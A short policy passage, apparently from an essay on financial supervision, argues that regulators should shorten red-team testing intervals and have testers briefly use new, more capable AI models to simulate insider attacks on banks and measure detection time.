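Like patch deadlines, the three-day wait before telling a regulator and the three-year gap between simulated attacks become less suitable as attackers speed up. Supervisors could shorten the gap between tests without repeating the full 12-week exercise. For example, when a new model does much better than its predecessors, they could have testers use it for a few days to attack a bank's network from the inside and measure how long the bank takes to notice them and cut them off.
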